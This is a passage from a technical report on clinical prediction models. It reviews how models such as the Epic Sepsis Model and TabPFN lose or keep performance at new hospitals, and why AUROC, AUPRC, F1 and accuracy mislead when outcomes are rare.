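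AUROC varied widely between hospitals, from 0.688 to 0.933, partly by chance. If a hospital has 500 patients and 40 deaths, an AUROC of 0.85 has a margin of error of about ±0.08. This could explain most of the difference between 0.85 and 0.933, but not the larger difference between 0.85 and 0.688. The accuracy of the predicted risks also varied. For every 100 deaths the model predicted, one hospital had 56 and another had 143.

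Johnson and colleagues then compared this model with one trained only on local patients. At the largest test hospital, the model trained elsewhere had an AUROC of 0.849. The local model had an AUROC of 0.614 when trained on few patients and 0.796 when trained on 2,400. Other hospitals showed a similar pattern. For a hospital with a few thousand past patients, a model trained on data from many other hospitals may therefore rank patients better than a local model, even after some loss in transfer.

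Rockenschaub and colleagues cite two later studies that looked for a drop in performance between groups of eICU patients and found little. They suggest that with 208 hospitals in the data, almost any test hospital has a similar one in the training set. But all of these hospitals used the same telemedicine programme, so their records may be more alike than those of hospitals in general.

### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

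Many hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model as a finished model. Epic, the vendor of their record system, released version 1 in 2018. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a penalised regression with fixed coefficients, so every hospital received the same weights regardless of its patient population.

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on three sites. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, combined three independent studies and found an AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). One of those studies covered 38,455 admissions at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold used there, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it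 flagged had sepsis.

Another of the three studies covered nine hospitals in one network, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs, 0.54 and 0.56, had the highest sepsis rates, about 12%, while the two with the highest AUROCs had rates below 5%. A higher event rate does not by itself lower the AUROC, so the high rates are more likely a sign of something else that does, such as sicker patients whose sepsis is hard to distinguish from their other illnesses.

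The pooled figure has a narrower base than the 11 sites counted by Patel and colleagues suggest, because nine belong to that one network and the other two are both studies from the University of Michigan. Including other evaluations widens the range further. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports external AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

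Moving the model to new hospitals does not explain the whole gap between Epic's figures and the later ones. Wong and colleagues point out that the original comparison used sepsis labels that were not based on clinical criteria. Changing the definition of a case can lower the AUROC even if the patients stay the same.

### Version 2 at four health systems

In version 2, released in 2022, Epic replaced the regression with gradient-boosted trees, adopted a clinical definition of sepsis and let each customer tune the model on its own past patients. All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues tuned the model before going live, so the study tested locally tuned models on later patients at the same health system. That should be an easier test than using one fixed model everywhere.

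The 227,091 encounters took place between August 2023 and March 2025. The analysis used scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, with each site's alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
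| AUROC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUROC per prediction, next 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Alerts per correct alert, next 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

Epic's own tests of version 2 gave AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86. The AUROC was just below that range at Michigan, within it at Oregon, and above it at Emory and MetroHealth. The main finding is therefore variation between sites rather than a general decline, and a hospital that bought the model could have seen worse or better performance than Epic reported.

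The thresholds differ even more than the AUROCs. Even after local tuning, a threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory. Michigan would have missed many of the patients it caught if it had used Emory's threshold, and Emory's staff would have received many more alerts with Michigan's.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the results differed partly because Emory and MetroHealth had more sepsis that was already developing when patients arrived, which is easier to detect than sepsis that begins during a long and complicated stay. They also point to the types of hospital included. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large referral centres, while the other two systems included community or safety-net hospitals. Although Emory had more of the easier cases, its median time from the first correct alert to sepsis was 1.9 hours, compared with 7.3 hours at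 Michigan.

Hospitals also differ in how quickly they obtain a blood count. Epic advises against using a score from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis before the model could give a usable score. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they count as missed, the model detected about 42% of cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory, instead of 60% at both.

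The results are much weaker per prediction than per encounter. Patients in Michigan had a median of 93 scores each, and most were calculated when sepsis was not about to begin. Only 1% to 4% of the scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours, and 3% to 5% within 12 hours. The figures per encounter are higher because one early alert counts as correct even if sepsis begins days later.

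Version 2 still did better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. Version 1 kept running silently at the same sites, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%. Because the type of model, the outcome definition and the local tuning all changed together, the comparison does not show which change helped. Alerts may also have inflated the results by prompting doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that define a sepsis case, although sepsis rates did not rise.

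### Other Epic tools and other sepsis models

Epic's other models give a more mixed picture than version 1 of the sepsis model. Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 studies in all, with more than 2.3 million patients. These are their pooled results for four tools used on patients:

| Tool | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled external AUROC | Cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 0.80 | 0.79 | 15 |
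| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 11 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 7 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |

The deterioration index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death on the ward, almost matched Epic's figure on average. But its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals listed under the Yale New Haven health system, and was 0.63 in a study of 500 patients with COVID-19. Apart from the sepsis model, the end-of-life index fell furthest below Epic's figure. However, two of its three external cohorts contained only cancer patients, whose risk of death probably varies less than in a general population, and that alone would lower the AUROC.

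Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, pooled 34 studies of sepsis models and found an average AUROC of 0.913, with a confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates where a comparable model's AUROC would fall in a new setting, ran from 0.660 to 0.983. The prediction interval is more useful to a hospital about to install a sepsis model, because the AUROC at a single hospital can differ widely from the average.

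Even the average probably overstates how well a model would perform in daily use. Most of the studies were retrospective, and when a study had several models, Lee and colleagues could select the best-performing clinically relevant one. The studies also shared patients, because nine used MIMIC-III and four used MIMIC-IV, both from the same Boston hospital.

### Tabular foundation models at a second hospital

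Few studies have given a tabular foundation model labelled examples from one hospital and tested it at another. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did so on a small scale in *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model*. They tried to identify a form of asthma whose main or only symptom is a cough from 54 routine blood results. The labelled examples came from 428 patients at one hospital in Wuhan between 2021 and 2024. They tested the model on other patients from the same hospital and years, on patients from that hospital in 2025, and on patients from a second hospital of the same university.

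| Test patients | Number | TabPFN AUROC (95% interval) | XGBoost AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital, same years | 105 | 0.964 (0.931–0.992) | 0.890 (0.825–0.956) |
| Same hospital, 2025 | 59 | 0.925 (0.839–0.979) | 0.846 (0.742–0.950) |
| Second hospital, 2025 | 78 | 0.858 (0.763–0.943) | 0.912 (0.842–0.982) |

TabPFN's AUROC fell by 0.039 in the later year and by 0.106 at the second hospital. The later test had only 59 patients, so chance could easily explain the smaller fall. The fall at the second hospital is probably real, but the published intervals are compatible with a fall of about 0.01 to 0.20.

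TabPFN did better than XGBoost on the internal test, but XGBoost did better at the second hospital. Choosing a model by the internal test might therefore have been a mistake, although the intervals overlap too much to be sure. With a 50% threshold for both models, TabPFN missed 10 of the second hospital's 35 patients with asthma and wrongly flagged 6 of the 43 without it, while XGBoost missed 3 and wrongly flagged 16. Almost half of the patients in every group had asthma, so the study provides no evidence about rare outcomes.

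In *Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used TabPFN to predict kidney injury during a hospital stay from data recorded in the 24 hours before admission. The model used 10,000 patients from a large Chinese medical centre as context. Its AUROC was 0.953 on other patients from that centre and 0.859 on Boston patients in the MIMIC-IV dataset.

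Xu and colleagues call the performance in Boston robust, and 0.859 is a good AUROC, but the drop is large. The share of patient pairs that the model ranked in the wrong order rose from about 5% to 14%. Some of this loss may have come from inputs missing in MIMIC-IV. The team had to refit the model on the columns that both hospitals had, and they tested this version in Boston instead of the original.

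The choice of test patients also affects measured performance. Of 40,960 eligible patients in Boston, the main analysis kept only the 3,850 with no more than four missing inputs. Between 27% and 51% of the remaining patients had kidney injury, depending on how strict this filter was, compared with 11.7% at the Chinese centre. The strictest filter gave the highest AUROC. Including all eligible patients lowered it only slightly, which supports the result, but a hospital would also have to make predictions for patients with incomplete records.

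### Tests on deliberately shifted data

Benchmarks can compare more methods under distribution shift than a hospital study can, but the shifts are less realistic. An early example, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023), assembled 15 prediction tasks and held out a different kind of person or place in each. It tuned 19 methods on the original population and measured their accuracy on both the original and held-out populations. The study predates the current tabular foundation models.

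Models lost accuracy when tested on patients who differed from the original population. Accuracy fell by 6.3 percentage points for predicting death in intensive care when the type of insurance differed, by 6.1 points for predicting sepsis when the length of stay differed, and by 5.9 points for predicting readmission of patients with diabetes when the admission source differed. The largest fall, 34 points, was in a task about school pupils' answers. No method consistently beat boosted trees. Methods that did well on the original population also tended to do well on the new one, which gives some support to using ordinary benchmarks to shortlist methods. Methods designed for robustness lost less accuracy between populations, mainly because they were less accurate on the original one.

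The accuracy gap tended to be larger where the event rate had changed more. Part of the reason may be that accuracy itself depends on the event rate. A model that predicts no event for anyone is 97% accurate where 3% of patients have the event and 91% accurate where 9% do. Its accuracy drops six points, as much as in the hospital tasks, even though its ability to rank patients has not changed.

TableShift can't show how often models fail in new places, because Gardner and colleagues included only tasks on which well-tuned models performed significantly worse on shifted data. None of its hospital tasks tests models on a hospital excluded from training, either.

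Cheng and colleagues later tested TabPFN v2 on nine datasets, three from TableShift and six from a related benchmark. XGBoost was more accurate than TabPFN on average under concept shift, such as when a model trained to predict income in California was applied to Puerto Rico. Its lead was smaller under covariate shift. Across four performance measures on the shifted data, CatBoost ranked 2.0 on average among seven methods, XGBoost 2.25 and TabPFN 4.25. Only two of the nine datasets concern health, and both are about diabetes.

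Cheng and colleagues also tested the effect of missing columns, the problem seen in Boston. Using 12 datasets from various fields, they made some inputs unavailable after training and filled in substitute values. On tasks with two outcomes, losing a fifth of the columns lowered TabPFN's accuracy from 0.852 to 0.809, CatBoost's from 0.869 to 0.834 and XGBoost's from 0.842 to 0.766. They describe TabPFN as especially vulnerable to lost columns, but XGBoost lost more accuracy here. A new hospital that does not record some of the inputs is therefore a problem for boosted trees as well.

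### Nineteen years of a kidney registry

There is less evidence about losses over long periods. Campos, Rocha and colleagues, in *Beyond Single-Objective Accuracy*, used a Brazilian registry of 67,267 patients with kidney disease, covering 1997 to 2015. For each year from 2007, they predicted which patients would die that year. They refitted the tree models on the preceding years and gave the foundation models examples from the same period. This imitates a hospital that updates its model every year, so any losses found remain despite updating.

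Performance dropped suddenly in 2012, when changes to billing rules altered how often the registry recorded certain drugs. The death rate hardly changed that year. A more serious disruption came in 2015, when records for the year were cut short and the recorded death rate fell from about 10% to 4.2%. TabPFN's F1 score for deaths, which combines PPV and sensitivity, was 0.103 that year, against an average of 0.221 over the whole test period. XGBoost scored 0.164, against an average of 0.238. Drift-Resilient TabPFN, the version trained on tables that change over time, had the highest scores, with 0.212 in 2015 and an average of 0.316.

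These results should be interpreted cautiously because F1 normally falls when an outcome becomes rarer, even if a model ranks patients just as well. The order of the methods is also uncertain. The foundation models received at most about 3,000 examples of each outcome, while the trees used all of the balanced training data. Campos and colleagues name XGBoost as the leader in 2015 in one comparison, but Drift-Resilient TabPFN has the higher F1 for deaths in another.

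Both losses coincided with a change in record-keeping, and yearly updating did not prevent either. A model refitted on data up to 2014 had no examples of the shortened records from 2015. Hospitals face the same problem when they install new software or change a billing code, and they usually know the date of the change in advance.

### Where the losses were largest

Distance between hospitals does not reliably predict how much a model's AUROC will drop. The largest measured drop came in a move from Amsterdam to the United States, and the kidney-injury model lost 0.094 between China and Boston. But the asthma model lost about as much between two hospitals of the same university, and the AUROC of version 1 of the Epic model varied by 0.18 within a single network.

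The loss also seems to depend on the outcome being predicted. In the four-database study, pooled models for death lost 0.03 to 0.05 in the cases shown above, while the pooled model for kidney injury in Switzerland lost 0.14. A recorded death depends much less on local testing and treatment habits than a recorded case of kidney injury or sepsis does. The logistic regression that held up well on average across American hospitals also predicted death, and it was trained on data from many hospitals.

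There is no sign that tabular foundation models avoid these losses, and whether they lose more than boosted trees is an open question. TabPFN lost more in the asthma study and did worse than XGBoost under concept shift, but Yang and colleagues had only 35 patients with asthma at the second hospital. Measuring an AUROC near 0.80 to within 0.05 takes about 110 events, and measuring it to within 0.02 takes about 680. At an event rate of 3%, that means roughly 3,700 and 23,000 patients.

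Testing a model on more patients from one hospital cannot establish how well it will perform at another. The Chinese kidney-injury model has been tested at one outside hospital, so the 40,960 patients there provide only one observation of how hospitals differ. In the nine-hospital network, each cohort had more than 33,000 admissions, enough to measure every AUROC precisely, but testing only at the hospital where the AUROC was 0.72 would not have revealed that it was 0.54 at another.

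## Why common scores mislead when the outcome is rare

Suppose a model flags 60% of the patients who will have an event (a sensitivity of 60%) and wrongly flags 5% of those who will not (a specificity of 95%). The usefulness of its alerts depends on how common the event is. The table shows the model's results for 10,000 patients at three event rates.

| Event rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | PPV | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy if nobody is flagged |
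|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 450 | 57% | 0.59 | 91.5% | 90.0% |
| 3% | 180 | 485 | 27% | 0.37 | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| 0.5% | 30 | 498 | 5.7% | 0.10 | 94.8% | 99.5% |

Positive predictive value (PPV) follows from sensitivity, specificity and the event rate $\pi$:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \pi)}$$

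As the event becomes rarer, correct alerts fall from 600 to 30, while false alerts barely change. The AUROC stays the same if only the prevalence changes.

### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, (TP + TN) / N, where TP and TN are the numbers of true positives and true negatives. When the event rate is low, nearly all correct classifications are true negatives. In the table, accuracy rises as the alerts get worse, and at event rates of 3% and 0.5%, a program that never sends an alert has higher accuracy than the model.

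Accuracy also gives missed events and false alerts equal weight, so the threshold that maximises it is a predicted risk of 50%. That threshold is probably why TabPFN missed most of the re-fractures in Jining.

F1 gives a program that never sends an alert a score of zero:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{PPV} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{PPV} + \text{sensitivity}} = \frac{2\,TP}{\text{alerts} + \text{events}}$$

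The second form shows which alerts raise F1. One more alert, for a patient with risk $p$, adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if $p$ is more than half the current F1. At the 3% event rate, where F1 is 0.37, the risk must be above about 19%. A hospital that wants alerts for risks of 10% or more would lower its F1 by following that policy. The cut-off is half the model's F1, regardless of how harmful a missed case is.

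F1 also depends on which outcome the developer labels as positive. At the 3% event rate, the same alerts give an F1 of 0.37 if the event is the positive class and 0.97 if staying well is the positive class.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) assessed 32 measures against two requirements and found that only F1 failed both. First, a measure should be proper, meaning that wrong probabilities can't score better on average than the correct ones. Second, it should either describe only statistical performance or properly account for the harm of each kind of error.

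They illustrate the first requirement with a model that estimates the risk of cancer in 894 women with an ovarian tumour. The model's estimates were too low on average. After the team adjusted the estimates to fit these women, nearly all the improper summary measures of classification, which include accuracy and F1, got worse at the recommended 10% threshold. About half of the women had cancer, so the problem is not limited to rare outcomes.

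### Two models with the same AUROC

Unlike accuracy and F1, the AUROC needs no threshold. For $n_1$ patients with the event and $n_0$ without it, the formula is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0} \sum_{i\,:\,\text{event}} \; \sum_{j\,:\,\text{no event}} \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j]$$

Here $s$ is a patient's score, and the bracket is 1 if the patient with the event scores higher, 0 if that patient scores lower, and one half if they tie. Every pair has the same weight, wherever the two patients are in the ranking.

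The AUPRC is the area under a curve of PPV (precision) against sensitivity (recall). Software usually computes it as an average over the patients who have the event:

$$\text{AUPRC} \approx \frac{1}{n_1} \sum_{i\,:\,\text{event}} \text{PPV}(s_i)$$

where $\text{PPV}(s_i)$ is the PPV the model would have if the hospital set the threshold at patient $i$'s score.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated two models that show the difference. Both have an AUROC of 0.80. Model A gives some of the patients with the event very high scores but scatters the rest across the whole range. Model B gives most of them fairly high scores, but many patients without the event score just as high. If $f$ is the share of event-free patients whom a model flags, the score distributions in the simulation give

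$$\text{sensitivity}_A = f^{1/4} \qquad\qquad \text{sensitivity}_B = 1 - (1 - f)^4$$

If two models score 10,000 patients with an event rate of 3%, and each model's threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of the event-free patients (97 people), model A catches 95 of the 300 events and model B catches 12. The AUPRC reflects this gap, at 0.36 for A and about 0.09 for B. Model B does better only at thresholds too low for most wards. For example, at thresholds that wrongly flag half of the event-free patients, B catches 94% of events and A catches 84%.

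### The case for AUPRC

Saito and Rehmsmeier argued that precision-recall plots are more informative than ROC plots when the outcome is rare. One of their examples was a point on a ROC curve where the model flags 50% of events and 16% of event-free cases. About 75% of the flagged cases are events when the two classes are equal in size, but only about 25% are when there are ten event-free cases for every event. The ROC curve is identical in both situations, so a reader who sees only the curve may think the model is equally good in both.

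In a test of five gene-finding programs on 111 true genes and 13,444 false candidates, RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but a higher AUPRC, 0.106. Someone who can check only the highest-scoring candidates may well prefer MiRFinder.

Ozenne, Subtil and Maucort-Boulch (2015) made the medical version of the argument in *The precision-recall curve overcame the optimism of the receiver operating characteristic curve*. At a prevalence of 1%, they found AUROCs above 0.9 alongside PPVs and AUPRCs below 0.2, so a hospital can learn little from an AUROC of 0.9 about how many of its alerts will be false. They also found that the AUPRC tracked the PPV more closely than the AUROC did, with a correlation of 0.995 compared with 0.724. That is a weak argument for AUPRC as a measure of ranking, since an average of PPVs is bound to follow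 the PPV.

The advice spread widely and is still common. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, trace it to an aside in a much-cited 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, who warned that ROC curves can look too optimistic when classes are very unequal. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which introduces a method for imbalanced data, repeats the advice, and *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) uses AUPRC to choose its final classifier for similar reasons.

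### Which ranking mistakes count

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim that AUPRC is better for rare outcomes. They first write both scores in terms of the false-positive rate, FPR, at the score $t$ of each patient who has the event:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big] \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right]$$

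The important difference is the denominator on the right, which is the share of all patients who score above $t$. This share is tiny near the top of the ranking, so a false positive there lowers the AUPRC a lot. The AUROC does not apply this weighting.

Their second theorem concerns the smallest possible mistake, in which a patient without the event ranks just above one who has it. Correcting any such mistake raises the AUROC by the same amount, but it raises the AUPRC more when the two patients have higher scores. For example, in a group of 1,000 patients with 40 events, a patient without the event might rank first and one with the event second. Swapping them raises the PPV at the second patient's score from 1/2 to 1, which adds 0.0125 to the AUPRC. If the same mistake is at positions 200 and 201, with 30 events ranked above it, correcting it raises the PPV from 31/201 to 31/200 and adds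 only 0.00002. Either correction adds 0.000026 to the AUROC.

The published theorem is stated without exceptions, but it can fail when AUPRC is computed in the usual way. If a model ranked ten event-free patients first and then nine patients with the event, correcting the order at positions 20 and 21 could raise AUPRC more than correcting it at positions 10 and 11. The theorem holds if PPV falls steadily down the ranking, as it roughly does with a useful model.

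McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on the consequences of errors rather than on the event rate. If nobody has yet decided how a model will be used, there is no reason to value correcting one error over another, so they recommend AUROC. They also recommend it for early cancer screening, where missing a case does great harm and the patients at risk of being missed have low scores. Their example of a good use for AUPRC is choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests, where only the top few matter.

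### Does AUPRC favour groups with more events?

The third theorem concerns a cohort of two groups, one with a much lower event rate than the other. If the model is perfectly calibrated for the lower-rate group, and that group's event rate is low enough, the correction that adds most to the AUPRC will almost certainly involve two patients from the other group. This is because low-risk patients rarely reach the top of the ranking, where corrections have the most effect. A hospital that chose a model by its AUPRC across all wards could therefore end up with one that had improved mainly on the wards with the highest event rates.

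McDermott and colleagues compared AUROC and AUPRC using artificial data with two groups of patients, whose event rates were 5% and 1%. At each step, they made 15 slightly shuffled versions of the ranking and kept the one with the best overall score. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, while selecting by AUPRC improved it in the 5% group and worsened it in the 1% group. However, each group had only 100 patients, so the 1% group would have had about one event per dataset.

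The evidence from real data is weaker. The team trained XGBoost models on four public datasets, one of them from intensive care, and compared groups by sex and by race. The results were mixed where the groups had similar event rates, but where the rates differed more, AUPRC favoured the group with more events more strongly than AUROC did. Across the eight comparisons, this effect grew with the difference in event rates (correlation 0.905), but no real dataset came close to the fivefold ratio in the artificial data. The bias is plausible and worth checking for, but its size in hospital data is still unknown.

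### What AUPRC's defenders can answer

Weighting the top of the ranking heavily can help on a ward where nurses have time for only a few alerts per shift. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC for tasks that must limit the share of false alarms, because even a small false-positive rate can produce many false alarms when events are rare. The table at the start of this section shows this situation, and McDermott and colleagues' theorems do not contradict it.

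Van Calster and colleagues object that AUPRC ignores true negatives, who in a hospital are patients spared an unnecessary intervention. This objection is weaker when two models are tested on the same patients than when the cohorts differ. With the same patients, the total number of patients and the number of events are fixed, so two models with the same sensitivity and PPV must also have the same number of true negatives.

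Richardson and colleagues agree that the top of the ranking may deserve more attention, but would measure it with a partial AUROC, which covers only thresholds that flag up to, say, 10% of event-free patients. In their simulations, this measure separated models like A and B and did not change with the event rate. Van Calster and colleagues reject this measure too. A fixed limit on the false-positive rate leads to different risk thresholds in different hospitals, so the limit does not reflect any particular judgement about when to act.

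AUROC and AUPRC can't replace a count of the cases a model would identify. *Salvaging Forbidden Treasure in Medical Data* (2025) compares methods for predicting suicide attempts from medical records. A new method and the simpler version it built on had similar AUROCs and AUPRCs, but if a hospital flagged 5% of patients, the new method would identify 20% more cases.

### Why AUPRCs from different cohorts are not comparable

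An AUPRC of 0.30 would be excellent where 0.5% of patients have the event and worthless where 30% do, because random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the event rate. Adjusting for this chance level does not make AUPRCs comparable across event rates. The next table shows model A at the three event rates used earlier, with an AUROC of 0.80 at each.

| Event rate | AUPRC | AUPRC minus chance | AUPRC divided by chance |
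|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.43 | 5 |
| 3% | 0.36 | 0.33 | 12 |
| 0.5% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 41 |

The model ranks patients equally well in all three cohorts. Subtracting the chance level from its score makes the model look worst where the event is rarest, while dividing the score by the chance level makes the model look best there. Richardson and colleagues found the same in simulations with event rates of 1%, 10% and 50%. No simple adjustment worked, because the effect of the event rate depends on the shape of each model's curve.

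Sofaer, Hoeting and Jarnevich (2019), in *The area under the precision‐recall curve as a performance metric*, recommend AUPRC for finding rare species but warn that no single measure gives an absolute index for comparing datasets. If a model's AUPRC falls from 0.36 to 0.20 at a new hospital, the team should check whether the event rate is also lower there before concluding that the model ranks patients less well.

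AUROCs from different cohorts are not fully comparable, because AUROC changes with the mix of patients even when every predicted risk is correct. Van Calster and colleagues advise against using any performance measure to rank models tested on different populations.

### What the current guidance recommends

Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every study report the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the event. The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps this list. Studies may also report sensitivity with specificity, or PPV with negative predictive value (its counterpart for unflagged patients), as descriptive measures.

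The guidance defends AUROC only as a measure of ranking and states that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful, whether the outcome is common or rare. It advises against AUPRC, partial AUROC and F1 because each mixes ranking with an unstated judgement about how much different errors matter. McDermott and colleagues are less strict and do not object to reporting AUROC and AUPRC together. Both teams would object to a study that picked its model by AUPRC merely because the outcome was rare.

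The AUROC can help a hospital see whether a model still ranks patients well at a new site. Sensitivity and PPV, measured at the planned threshold and the local event rate, show what share of events the model will catch and what share of its alerts will be correct. A hospital needs both kinds of measure because two models with an AUROC of 0.80 can differ as much as A and B.

### How few events blur a comparison

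A rare outcome also makes every score less certain, because a cohort of ordinary size contains few events. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives an approximate standard error for an AUROC of $A$:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1 - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_0 - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

$Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ is the probability that two random patients with the event both score higher than one random patient without it. $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$ is the probability that one random patient with the event scores higher than both of two random patients without it.

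An AUROC of 0.80 measured on 2,000 patients with 20 events has a standard error of about 0.06 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.92, so the model could be mediocre or excellent. With 200 events among 20,000 patients, the same AUROC has a standard error of 0.019 and an interval of 0.76 to 0.84.

The improvement comes almost entirely from the extra events. If the hospital collected 20,000 patients but still had only 20 events, the standard error would stay at 0.06. When events are rare and the AUROC is 0.80, the standard error is close to $0.27/\sqrt{n_1}$, where $n_1$ is the number of events, so halving it takes four times as many events.

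*Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025) reports simulations based on mental health records in which 0.92% of the outcomes were suicide attempts. The bias and variability of the AUROC depended on the number of events, not the event rate, and the bias was close to zero with 1,000 events. A low event rate is therefore no reason to distrust an AUROC from a very large database. PPV and accuracy, however, depended on the event rate even in large samples.

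These errors are large compared with the gaps between leading methods. In the registry comparison by Shaktah and colleagues, for example, most differences between TabPFN and its best rival were within 0.02. If two teams tested two equally good models on separate groups of patients with 200 events each, the difference between their AUROCs would have a margin of error of about ±0.05, so a gap of 0.02 could easily arise by chance.

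Testing both models on the same patients is more precise, because a patient who is hard to rank usually lowers both scores. If $r$ is the correlation between the errors in the two AUROCs, and each has standard error $SE$, then

$$SE_{\text{difference}} = SE\,\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

With 200 events and a correlation of 0.9, the margin of error falls to about ±0.017, which is just small enough to detect a difference of 0.02 but not one of 0.01. With 20 events, the margin is still ±0.05. Readers cannot calculate this margin from separate intervals for each model, so studies should also report an interval for the difference.

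The AUPRC can be more sensitive than the AUROC to the order of the highest-ranked patients. With 20 events, swapping the first two patients can change the AUPRC by 0.025, while the AUROC changes by less than 0.0001. Having few events also weakens the model itself. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) found that at a 3% event rate, even models developed on 3,000 patients, about 90 of whom had the event, often gave poorly calibrated risks.

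### Average ranks hide the rarest outcome

Benchmarks often summarise a method by its average rank over many tasks. Suppose a benchmark compares eight methods on 14 tasks. A method that comes first on 13 tasks and last on one has an average rank of 1.5. It therefore ranks above a method that comes second every time, even if the task on which it comes last is predicting the rarest and most serious outcome.

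*FoMoH* (Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) compared foundation models with conventional methods, such as logistic regression and boosted trees, on 14 tasks at Columbia University's hospital in New York. Unlike TabPFN, these foundation models read a patient's record as a sequence of events. One of them, MOTOR, had the second-best average rank for AUROC, 2.57, ahead of the best conventional method at 3.43. It was the best model for predicting readmission but among the worst for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a rare blood cancer. On the less common outcomes, conventional methods often beat all the foundation models.

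MOTOR's average rank accurately summarises its overall record, but it would mislead a hospital that wanted to predict leukaemia. Listing the results by task, with the number of events beside each, would prevent this. It would also show when a poor rank is based on so few events that it could be due to chance.

### Testing on a balanced sample

Some researchers discard most event-free patients to make a dataset smaller or easier to learn from. This can be reasonable in training, as with eCARTv5, but doing it to the test set distorts the results. The model at the start of this section has a PPV of 92% when half the test patients have the event, but 27% on a ward with a 3% event rate and 5.7% when the rate is 0.5%. Compared with the 3% ward, the balanced test set also raises the model's F1 from 0.37 to 0.73 and model A's AUPRC from 0.36 to 0.84.

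If researchers discard event-free patients at random, sensitivity, specificity and the AUROC stay the same on average. But keeping only clearly healthy patients for comparison changes these scores, because it removes the event-free patients who are hardest to tell apart from patients who had the event. Pang and colleagues avoided the problems with both approaches by keeping the true event rate in every task.

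If event-free patients were discarded at random, weighting can correct the PPV. Suppose a test set keeps all 300 patients with the event and 300 of the 9,700 without it. Each remaining event-free patient then represents about 32. In this sample, the model sends 180 correct alerts and 15 false ones. Those 15 represent 485 false alerts on the ward, which brings the PPV back to 27%. This estimate is less precise than one from all 10,000 patients because it depends on only 15 false alerts.

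## Whether the predicted risks are right

A hospital that sends an alert when a patient's predicted risk reaches 10% needs the predicted risks to be accurate, and the AUROC does not measure that. When the outcome is rare, rebalancing the training data or developing the model on too few patients makes inaccurate predicted risks more likely.

### Four measures of calibration

This example again uses the five kinds of patient from the first section, with 100 of each. The invented model below ranks them correctly, but the risks it predicts are too extreme.

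| Patients | Predicted risk | Events per 100 | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 2 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.7% | 4 | 3.3 |
| C | 3.1% | 8 | 4.9 |
| D | 11.5% | 15 | 3.5 |
| E | 43.5% | 30 | 13.5 |

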